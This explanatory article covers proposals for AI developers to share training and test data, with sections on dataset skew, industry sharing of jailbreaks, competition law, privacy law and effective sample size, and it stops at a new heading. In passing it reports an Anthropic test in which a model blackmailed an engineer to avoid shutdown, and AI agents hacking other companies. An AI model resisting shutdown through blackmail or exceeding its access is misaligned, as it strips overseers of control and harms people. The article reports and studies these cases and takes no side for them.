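# Sharing training and evaluation data between AI developers

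## What developers could exchange and what the exchange is meant to correct

Data sharing between AI developers is the exchange of training or test material among companies that build competing AI models. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then uses much smaller collections in later stages to shape how the model answers people. Each developer assembles its own mix of data, partly from public sources and partly from its staff, contractors and users, and each mix has many examples of some situations and few of others. An exchange might help both developers when one has plenty of the data the other is short of. The idea is still a proposal, as no frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) are publicly known to have swapped training data for this purpose.

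### Cases, targets and gaps

Developers could exchange cases, which are single items of data such as a question with an approved answer, a conversation marked as harmful, or a test question. The approved answer or mark is the case's label. It records someone's judgement about the right behaviour, and that judgement can be wrong or contested.

The target distribution is the mix of situations in which a model is meant to behave well. With these situations sorted into groups, q(g) is group g's share of the target and p(g) is its share of a dataset. The dataset has skew if p(g) and q(g) differ for some group. It has a coverage gap if q(g) is above zero and the dataset contains hardly any cases from g, or none. A developer with a few Polish cases can reduce skew by giving them more weight in training, but reweighting can't help if it has none. Whether a dataset has skew or a coverage gap also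 depends on how finely the groups are drawn, since a dataset with equal amounts of English and "other languages" may contain no Latvian.

Somebody has to choose q, because the data don't determine it, and the choice depends partly on whose judgement the model is supposed to follow. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines this question for annotators, the people whom developers pay to judge a model's answers. If annotators stand in for the designers, it is expected, and not a defect, that they resemble the designers. If annotators have some authority of their own over how the model should behave, leaving out parts of the public is unfair to the people left out, regardless of how it affects the quality of the answers. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same dataset is skewed.

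### What a developer holds, and how it becomes lopsided

Pretraining text, which is used in the first stage of training, is skewed toward English. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented in the archive, and in December 2024 it started a project that asks speakers of other languages to help correct this. Developers appear to add to the skew. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) generate text from an empty prompt and counted the languages in the output. The English share was much higher than in Common Crawl. The method assumes that the mix of languages a model generates at random mirrors the mix in its training text. The paper checked this assumption against Llama 2, one of the few models whose developer has published the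 language mix of its training text.

Some of this skew is deliberate. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter open model, says that multilingual data made up 4% of the pretraining corpus. The developers found that this mix improved performance in smaller languages while maintaining it in Chinese and English, but that lower-quality text in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably harm the Chinese and English scores. A developer that imported such text from a competitor would run the same risk.

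Developers could also exchange human preference judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, so the skew comes from who the annotators are. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's annotators were largely white crowd workers, and OpenAI, for GPT-3, chose annotators who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%). Choosing for agreement presumably also excludes people who see things differently. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents a bias against African American Language in reward models, which learn from such judgements to score answers automatically. The choice of annotators may be one cause. Outsiders can seldom trace such a bias to its source because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026)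 points out, public preference datasets rarely record annotators' demographics in detail.

The choice of annotators also changes the labels, so a developer that uses another's judgements inherits that instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

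Safety-training cases are prompts paired with an approved answer or refusal. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. The way cases are produced creates further gaps. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a typical pipeline in which a program generates a refusal for each harmful prompt and keeps the pair only if the refusal passes a check. Harmful prompts without an accepted refusal therefore drop out of the training data, although nobody decided that they were unimportant. There can be even fewer examples of their harmless counterparts, which a model needs to avoid refusing a whole topic.

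Many developers also train misuse classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or answers for prohibited content. Their training data depends on company policy, since a classifier needs examples of what the company forbids. If one company bans automated election campaigning and another permits it, the first will have thousands of labelled examples of such requests, while the second will have none or will have labelled them harmless. Classifiers can disagree even when given the same rules. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave three models the same labelling instructions, and two of them, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, disagreed enough that the researchers kept only the prompts both marked as unsafe.

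Test sets lean towards failures that somebody has already noticed, since a failure that no one has found yet has no test. Anthropic's test for "agentic misalignment", for example, places a model in a fictional company, gives it tools and a goal, and offers it an unethical option, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Agentic misalignment was one of several problems that surfaced when Anthropic assessed Claude 4, the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training.

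Finally, a developer's incident records depend on who its users are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier analysis. Some of the gap comes from the different denominators, but Chatterji and colleagues also attribute part of it to different users. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report also put computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations, and its June 2026 report found that people in such occupations made up roughly 30% of the Claude users it surveyed, compared with 4% of US employment. Coding accidents therefore probably make up a larger share of Anthropic's incident records than of OpenAI's, which probably have a larger share of problems with homework, health or everyday advice, though neither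 company has published a breakdown that would confirm this.

### Why a gap matters

A model may behave well in situations that its training did not cover, but nobody has ensured that it will. The best-documented example is again from the Claude 4 family, in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of an Anthropic test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, that training for other abilities had caused it, or that safety training had failed to cover situations like the test. It mainly favours the third. Nearly all of the safety data consisted of ordinary chat without tool use, while the test gave the model tools. The paper suggests that in situations its safety training did not cover, a model falls back on what it absorbed from pretraining, including fiction about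 dangerous machines. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the quality of the answers in the training data mattered more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. They first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers to include ethical reasoning brought it down to about 3%. They then matched their best result with one twenty-eighth of the text, using chats quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are a developer's experiments on its own models, and they concern one family of failures. Still, they count against valuing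 another company's data simply by how many of the missing cases it contains.

More varied training data did help. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a further experiment in which researchers added tool descriptions and varied instructions to existing chat exercises without changing the users' requests. The model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail test and related tests, even though it never needed the tools.

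A model's results on harmful requests in English do not predict its results in other languages, which can be better or worse. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests in English and then in translation. Olmo 3.1 complied with none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 did worse in English than in translation. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS complied with fewer than 1% in every language group, although GPT-OSS also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests.

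To test the effect of training data, Krasnodębska and colleagues took Llama models whose refusals had been disabled and retrained them on different mixes of languages. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.06% of harmful requests in six lower-resource European languages (those with less text to train on). After balanced training on twelve languages, the figure was 0.77%, but the balanced set was also twelve times as large, so the improvement may have come partly from the extra data. In the 8-billion-parameter model the order reversed, with 3.29% after English-only training and 5.98% after balanced training.

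A model that fails in some language may still have the relevant knowledge. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that when models answered harmful requests in low-resource languages, their internal activity still registered the harm, and that amplifying a signal taken from high-resource languages restored refusals. If this holds generally, a developer may need fewer cases from other developers than the size of its model's failure suggests.

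### Four forms of exchange

In pooling, several developers contribute to a common dataset and draw from it. Each member receives the others' cases with their labels, and can infer from them which attacks once worked against a contributor's model, what the contributor's policy allows, and which languages it has neglected. Contributors permanently give up exclusive access to their data, since nobody can recall a copy. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that datasets which competitors lack, or do not even know about, can be an advantage, and that companies may have paid rights-holders for them. Disclosure might also expose copyrighted material that a company had scraped. Belfield is writing about descriptions of pretraining data, and sharing the text itself would increase both risks.

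In a swap, each developer gives cases in return for cases. The recipient learns the same sort of thing as in a pool, but only from what its partner chose to give, and the giver knows who holds the copies. This limits the giver's loss but also the benefit, because the cases a developer would most like to keep back, such as attacks that still succeed, may be the ones its partner most needs. Private dealings between competitors also carry a legal risk, which Belfield thinks a third party or a government process could reduce.

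A developer that holds data can give another developer access to it without transferring it. The holder could run its test set against the other developer's model and return the scores, or let the other developer train on the data inside a system that the holder controls. The recipient gets a measurement or an improved model, but learns less about individual cases than it would from a transfer. The holder does much of the work, and its data may not stay secret. If it sends test prompts to a model on the other company's servers, that company can read them and could then train on them.

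Sharing findings is the easiest form of exchange and the one with public examples. *Teaching Claude Why* disclosed to competitors that chat-only safety data had failed once the model had tools, and described what helped. *How People Use ChatGPT* reported the share of each topic in OpenAI's traffic, although no one on the research team saw users' messages. The recipient learns that a gap exists and perhaps how to close it, but has to produce the cases itself. The developer that shares the findings keeps its data but loses some reputation and any lead it had from knowing first.

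A developer can also produce the cases itself, as an alternative to all four. Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful terms from 2,500 English prompts, had a model translate the resulting templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms, some of them local. This yielded 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, which they have published for anyone to use. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels in a sample but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A developer can therefore fill an empty group quickly this way, but can be left unsure whether the cases are labeled correctly. Data from another developer has to be better than this to be worth the trouble of a deal.

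### A running example

Two imaginary developers make the question concrete. Each holds 10,000 safety-training cases.

| | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer B | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Both developers want a model that serves English speakers and speakers of other languages equally well, so each has chosen a target distribution of half English and half other languages. Their datasets are skewed in opposite directions, A's far more than B's. Neither has a coverage gap if "other languages" counts as a single group. How much either could gain from the other's cases can be calculated, but the result depends on assumptions that the table does not show: that the two developers would label a given prompt the same way, that their cases do not duplicate one another, and that a case from B is as useful to A's model as one of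 A's own.

B is also less typical than A. If most safety data are in English, as the survey of 144 datasets suggests, the developers A could exchange data with will mostly have mainly English data too. Their pooled data would be larger than any one developer's dataset but about as unbalanced.

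## What developers share today and what the law allows

AI developers exchange some safety information, but most of it concerns attacks on their models and little of it is training data. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The sharing is voluntary, and competition, privacy, copyright and contract law limit what developers can share.

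### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three categories of information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and data poisoning (an attacker planting data in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves). "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and what is known about the people behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

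The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. That clearly includes a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, but probably not a finding that a model gives bad medical advice in Latvian. Outsiders can't check exactly what the agreement covers because the Forum has not published the full text.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including "jailbreak repositories". These repositories are the closest thing in the public record to an exchange of cases between frontier developers. Each entry is presumably a prompt, or a recipe for writing prompts, that has worked against some model. To turn an entry into a safety-training case, the recipient would still have to add the approved answer.

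The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety and security. One is the safe development of models, which includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) "to address known safety gaps". The brief would therefore allow a member to take a competitor's jailbreaks, write new cases modelled on them, and use those to fill a gap in its own data. It does not report that any member has done this.

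The Forum has also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a detailed question about a virus. According to the February update, this work produced guidance on how models should answer such prompts, along with related evaluation datasets, and the Forum planned to say more about both later in 2026. The guidance may matter as much as the datasets, because developers whose policies differ can't rely on each other's labels.

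It is hard to judge how well the agreement works because only the Frontier Model Forum has reported on its results. The Forum claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it doesn't describe any improvement, count the items shared or break down contributions by member. Some members could be using what others share while contributing little, and outsiders wouldn't know. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. For now the participants are six American companies, whose data may well have many of the same gaps.

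Members also share signs that somebody is copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. The Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*) that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the companies were limiting what they shared because they didn't know what competition law allowed. Copying is a safety concern because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the companies' revenue, which makes it a less comfortable subject for competitors to discuss than jailbreaks.

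### Proposals for wider sharing

The Forum's agreement covers what its members choose to share. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a scheme with duties and deadlines. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft rules. Members would report cases in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) entered another organisation's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report certain near misses.

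| Action under the draft rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send the exchange a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

Members would have to keep the prompts, the agent's step-by-step record and its tool calls. These records would be useful for writing test questions and training cases because they show a real failure in the setting where it occurred. But under the draft, the exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend security controls, so other developers would receive the findings but might not receive the records.

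Getting developers to participate may be the harder problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the proposal, although its announcement followed incidents in which their models had hacked other companies. The exchange also offers no legal protection to a company that reports something damaging about itself. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the exchange was based on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to that system, but the exchange offers companies no such incentive.

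An earlier proposal covers flaws found by outsiders. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors that called for a standard report form. A report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates and, for bad outputs, estimate how often they occur. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public. The main argument for a central body is that flaws often transfer between models, so a prompt that defeats one may defeat several. Researchers who report a flaw often tell only one developer. Some don't report flaws because they fear legal action, since terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. The paper therefore calls for developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers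 who follow their rules.

A reproducible report of this kind is close to a test question. The frequency estimate would also help with skew, because a collection of failures alone doesn't show which ones are common.

The most recent plan is for a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar body in July, comparing it to FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic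 May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The body's reported functions are based on unnamed sources and could change. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, detailed standards for the companies' existing promises, and accreditation of auditors. The planners had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The list does not include exchanging training data, though common incident reports and tests would show developers where their data fall short. Meta, a member of the Forum, is not part of the plan, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

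### Older exchanges between technology companies

Internet platforms have shared data about abuse for longer than AI developers have, and have published more about the results. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against the sexual exploitation of children online, launched a programme called Lantern in November 2023. A company that finds an account breaking its child-safety rules uploads a "signal", such as an email address, a username or a web link. Other members check the signal against their own services and decide for themselves whether to act.

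According to the Tech Coalition's launch announcement, the file-hosting company Mega shared web links during the pilot, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The exchange combined Mega's knowledge of the links with Meta's ability to see who was posting them. This is better evidence than the Forum has offered, because it identifies the giver, the recipient and the outcome. But the figure is the programme's own, and it doesn't show how many of the removals were correct.

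Lantern also has an easier task than a pool of training cases would. Meta can investigate an account before it acts on a signal. A developer that receives 6,000 training cases can read a sample of them, but it can't see their effect until it trains a model on them.

A shared dataset can develop its own skew, as happened at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members exchange hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known image or video without receiving a copy. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes. The members had tied its scope largely to the United Nations' list of terrorist organisations, so most of the material came from Islamist groups, while far-right attackers often belonged to no listed group. In 2021 the GIFCT announced that it would widen the scope to include attackers'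 manifestos, among other material.

The database's rule for what went in meant that it would have held little far-right material even if every member had plenty. The Frontier Model Forum's three categories also determine what goes in. A pool built on them would contain many jailbreaks and weapons questions, regardless of what other failures the members' models had.

### Competition law

US competition law doesn't automatically ban rivals from exchanging information. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually judge cooperation between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits to competition against its harms.

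Exchanging training cases could both help and harm competition. It might give Polish speakers two good models to choose from instead of one. But training cases can reveal commercial plans, since a large batch of conversations about spreadsheets suggests that a spreadsheet product is coming. Two companies that draw on the same pool may also put less effort into improving on each other's data, and a company outside the pool may find it harder to compete with either.

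The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued guidelines for companies in 2000. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, these included a "safety zone", under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if its participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, they did so on the grounds that later court decisions had overtaken the guidelines and that the guidelines' methods of analysis were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

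The FTC and DOJ now judge each collaboration case by case on general principles, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026). From February to April 2026, they took public comments on new guidance and named data sharing as one of the topics. They were still working on the replacement guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

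The withdrawal probably affected the largest AI developers less than it affected most companies. In a market for frontier models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have had a combined share above 20%, so the safety zone would not have covered a pool of their data anyway. Exceeding the limit never made a collaboration illegal, but the companies had to defend it on its merits. They lost the agencies' explanation of how those merits would be weighed. Developers can still ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan.

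In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, partly because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. This reasoning applies well to a repository of jailbreaks, but less well to a large training set that shows which languages, tools and industries a developer is investing in.

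In the European Union, the equivalent prohibition is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts that pooling data can produce better products, including better-trained algorithms. When the data are commercially sensitive, the Commission advises that each participant should see only its own information and an aggregate of everyone else's, and that the pool should collect only what its purpose requires. It adds that an independent manager bound to secrecy could run such a pool. The Commission also warns that excluding competitors from a pool can harm them.

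This advice on aggregation suits statistics better than training cases. Developer B could usefully tell developer A that 60% of its safety cases are in languages other than English, but A can't train a model on that figure. To follow the advice with sensitive data, they would need a way for A's model to learn from B's cases without A seeing them, which some technical privacy methods attempt. A set of ordinary refusals may not be commercially sensitive, in which case the advice wouldn't apply.

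### The argument over an exemption

Some members of the US Congress want to settle the matter by statute. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment to the annual defence bill in July 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" about certain AI security risks from competition law. Assistance expressly includes data. The risks are:

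- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a model that undermines people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- a model that improves itself, or speeds up such improvement, in a way that could lead to any of these
- theft or dangerous development of AI by certain foreign states
- break-ins, copying or tampering that could lead to such harm or that benefit those states.

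The exemption would apply only if the recipient uses the material solely for security and has internal controls that limit other uses. No more than an insubstantial part of what the companies exchange could serve another purpose. Companies that are sued would have to prove that they met these conditions, so the exemption would give them a defence in court but would not prevent the lawsuit. Price-fixing, dividing up a market and boycotts would remain illegal. The amendment separately covers agreements to delay or limit development, which companies would have to report to the Attorney General in advance. A similar House text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would require them to notify the FTC as well.

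For the imaginary developers in the previous section, the exemption would depend on what the cases are about. It would probably cover Polish prompts that ask for help with nerve agents, but it would not cover prompts about self-harm, harassment or medical advice, which make up much of ordinary safety training. B would have to sort its 6,000 non-English cases first, since a mixed set could lose protection altogether. Training on Polish safety cases may also make a model better at Polish in general, and neither text specifies whether such a side effect counts as another purpose.

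The exemption had not become law by mid-September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence bill earlier in the year. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) gave Congress a slim chance of passing any AI proposal before the end of the year.

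Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known advocate of an exemption. In September 2026 he wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", mainly so that competitors could agree to slow down. The Frontier Model Forum argues more generally for legal protection, saying that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear liability or harm to their competitive position.

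By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, Claims Journal reported. Several competition experts agreed that existing law leaves room for coordination against catastrophic risks, and some cited the agencies' past statement on cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

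Others think an exemption would do harm. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the two together could shut out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter essay by aicentral, adds that the developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can be released, even if its concern for safety is sincere.

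These objections are strongest against a joint slowdown, which would restrict what companies sell. Exchanging cases restricts nothing directly. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption or current guidelines, and apparently no one has challenged them. Lehane seems to be right about that kind of material. But the fear of exclusion also applies to data. If the six largest developers pooled their best safety cases and kept them to themselves, Cohere would have to build the same coverage alone. Opening the pool to any developer that meets published security conditions would address much of this concern, but it would also put more copies of dangerous prompts in more hands.

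### Personal data, copyright and contracts

An exemption from competition law would leave other legal limits in place. Many of the most informative examples come from real conversations, which often contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing such data and generally can't reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A user who agreed to let one developer use their conversations to improve its models has not obviously agreed to let a competitor do the same.

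Removing names helps but may not be enough, since the details of a conversation can still identify the person. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names removed may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, even though they still are for the sender. That would make a swap easier for the recipient, but when the sender collects its users' data, it would still have to tell them who might receive the data.

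Correcting skew sometimes requires data that the GDPR specially protects, such as data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. For example, a developer may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its dataset to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not do. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so developers cannot use this exception to exchange them. They would need another legal ground, such as the explicit consent of the people concerned. Exchanging only the results of a bias test would avoid the problem, provided that the results identify nobody.

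Copyright similarly complicates the transfer itself. EU law lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access and the rights-holder has not opted out, but it does not expressly let them pass the copies on. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Another court could decide differently, but the judge treated acquiring a copy separately from training on it, so a developer that received text from a competitor would want to know how the competitor had obtained it. The issue is most serious for pretraining text and much less so for short prompts that a developer's own staff wrote for safety training.

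Contracts may block an exchange even if every statute allows it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. These terms are meant to stop distillation, but they can also cover safety data, because developers often have a model write the approved answers. If A's own model wrote the answers in A's 9,000 English cases, A can give B permission in the swap agreement. If a third company's model wrote some of the answers, A cannot waive that company's terms, and B might breach them by training on those answers. Agreements with annotation firms and data suppliers can also block an exchange if they limit use of the data to the company that paid for it.

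The developers would therefore have to settle these rights separately for each case. They can do that only if each case has provenance, a record of where it came from, who labelled it and what was done to it. If A has no record of which model wrote each answer in its 9,000 cases, it can't tell B which cases B is free to use.

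## Measuring a gap and predicting whether outside data will fill it

Before trading cases, a developer needs to know what it is missing and whether the other developer's cases would supply it. It can find the gap mostly by counting. Predicting the effect of outside data is harder. In several experiments that combined data from different sources, the larger dataset produced a worse model.

### Finding the gap

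The developer chooses a target distribution, sorts the target's cases into categories, compares the proportion of each category in its own dataset with the proportion in the target, and then tests its model in each category.

In practice the developer chooses the target, because nobody else has the authority to. It could use the mix of requests it already receives, the population it hopes to serve, equal shares for every language, or a mix that gives extra weight to rare requests that could do great harm. The choice is a value judgement because it determines how much worse the model may serve one group in order to serve another better. Even current traffic isn't neutral, because it underrepresents requests that the model handles badly. If a model answers badly in Latvian, for example, Latvian speakers will stop writing to it in Latvian.

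Categories can combine several features, such as language, topic, and whether the model has tools. Finer categories expose more gaps but leave fewer cases in each. Twelve languages, ten topics and two settings (with and without tools) make 240 categories, so a dataset of 10,000 cases would have an average of about 42 in each. Developers who want to compare their datasets also have to sort cases by the same rules. They can check this with little effort by separately sorting the same few hundred cases and comparing the results.

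A developer can make the comparison by dividing each language group's share of its cases by that group's share of the target. English makes up 90% of developer A's cases and 50% of its target, so A has 1.8 times the share of English it needs. Other languages make up the remaining 10% of its cases, a fifth of the share it needs.

A low share is only a reason to look closer, because models carry over some of what they learn from one category to another, as the smaller Llama model did in the experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues. Developer A needs outside data in a category only if its model also does badly there, and finding that out takes a fair number of test prompts. If the model passes 100 out of 100 Latvian prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

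Test results can also guide further data collection. *Representation Matters* (2021) simulates a developer that starts with a small pilot dataset and estimates how each group's accuracy depends on how much of the training data comes from each group. The developer then uses the estimate to decide which groups to collect more data from. A could use the same method to decide which categories of data to request from B. The paper also examines a setting where a simple curve is likely to be too crude to describe how accuracy depends on the mix of training data.

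### What reweighting can and can't do

A can correct some of its skew by reweighting. Each category's weight is its target share divided by its share of the dataset, which is 5 for A's non-English cases and about 0.56 for its English ones. But half of the result then depends on only 1,000 cases, and any oddity among them counts five times.

Effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of perfectly balanced cases that would be as informative as the skewed dataset after reweighting:

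n_eff = 1 / Σ [ q(g)² / n(g) ]

As before, q(g) is category g's share of the target. The number of cases in that category is n(g), and Σ means the sum over all categories. A developer can estimate a model's average score over the target by averaging the scores within each category and weighting those averages by the target shares. If scores vary about equally in every category, with variance σ², this estimate has a variance of σ² × Σ [ q(g)² / n(g) ]. A balanced dataset of n cases would give a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

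For A alone, the sum is 0.25/9,000 + 0.25/1,000, or about 0.000278, and one divided by that is 3,600. The other rows use the same calculation. Of the 1,000 random cases from B, 400 are in English and 600 are in other languages.

| A's dataset | English | Other languages | Total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| With 1,000 random cases from B | 9,400 | 1,600 | 11,000 | about 5,470 |
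| With 1,000 non-English cases from B | 9,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | about 6,545 |
| Full pool of A and B | 13,000 | 7,000 | 20,000 | 18,200 |

A's 10,000 cases are therefore worth only 3,600 balanced ones. More English data would barely help, because with only 1,000 non-English cases, even an unlimited supply of English ones would keep the figure below 4,000. Starting from A's current data, one more non-English case adds the equivalent of about 3.2 balanced cases, while one more English case adds 0.04. A should therefore ask for particular categories instead of a random selection, which requires B to have sorted its cases too. B's own dataset is worth 9,600 balanced cases, so full pooling would nearly double B's figure and multiply A's by five.

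All of these figures depend on the target. If A and B had decided that 90% of the target should be English, A's dataset would have no skew and an effective sample size of 10,000, while B's would have an effective sample size of only about 4,900. B would then need help instead of A.

Reweighting can't fill an empty category, because n(g) = 0 makes the sum in the formula infinite and the effective sample size zero. Pooling doesn't help if both developers have zero cases, so gaps common to all developers are a separate problem. Suppose that 1% of the target is Latvian, taken out of the share for other languages. If the full pool of 20,000 cases contains one Latvian case, its effective sample size falls from 18,200 to about 6,500, and if it contains none, to zero. An effective sample size of zero is too pessimistic as a forecast of how the model will behave, since the model may carry over what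 it learned from Polish. But the developers would need Latvian test cases from somewhere else to measure whether it had done so.

The formula is reliable for estimating a test score but only a rough guide to training. It leaves out what a model learns from one category and applies to another, and it treats every case in a category as equally good. A large neural network can also fit nearly all of its training cases whatever their weights, and reweighting may then have less effect than the formula implies.

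Reweighting also corrects only for features that somebody recorded. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official records. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and used weights to correct for who had answered. The smaller one had about 2,700 but a more carefully designed sample. On average, the larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37% and the smaller one by 14%. The people who answered the larger survey presumably differed from other Indians in ways that its weights didn't capture. Similarly, B's Polish cases might all come from one company's customer-service tool, and weighting by language would not correct for that.

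### How much outside data can help in theory

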